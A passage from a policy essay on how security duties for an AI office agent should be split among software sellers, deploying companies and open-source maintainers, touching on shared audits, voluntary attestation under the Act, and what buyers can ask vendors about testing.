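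This approach fails when there is no vendor, as with an agent that the company built for itself. Even when there is a vendor, only the company can decide who counts as a colleague and whether the agent needs a mailbox. If its security team wrote a rule that allows all outside email by default, the company can hardly blame the vendor for the leak.

Asking every company to inspect the shared code as well would be wasteful, and in practice most would skip it. If 1,000 companies each repeated a 25-day audit, they would spend 25,000 working days on the same code.

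Giving each party the duties it can check makes more sense. The seller should be responsible for whether the check runs on every route and fails closed, and the company for the rule and the agent's credentials. Maintainers should be responsible for how they handle reports of flaws. The companies that benefit from the shared code could pay for one audit together. The Act allows the Commission to set up voluntary attestation programmes for open-source software, which developers, users and manufacturers could start and pay for.

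Buyers don't need to wait for such a programme, because the Act leaves them free to demand more than the legal minimum when they choose a product. FINOS told the Financial Stability Board that assurance should apply to defined contexts rather than make unlimited claims of safety. For the office agent, the company could ask the vendor which version it tested, when, with which tools and mail permissions, and which routes the testers used to try to email an outsider.
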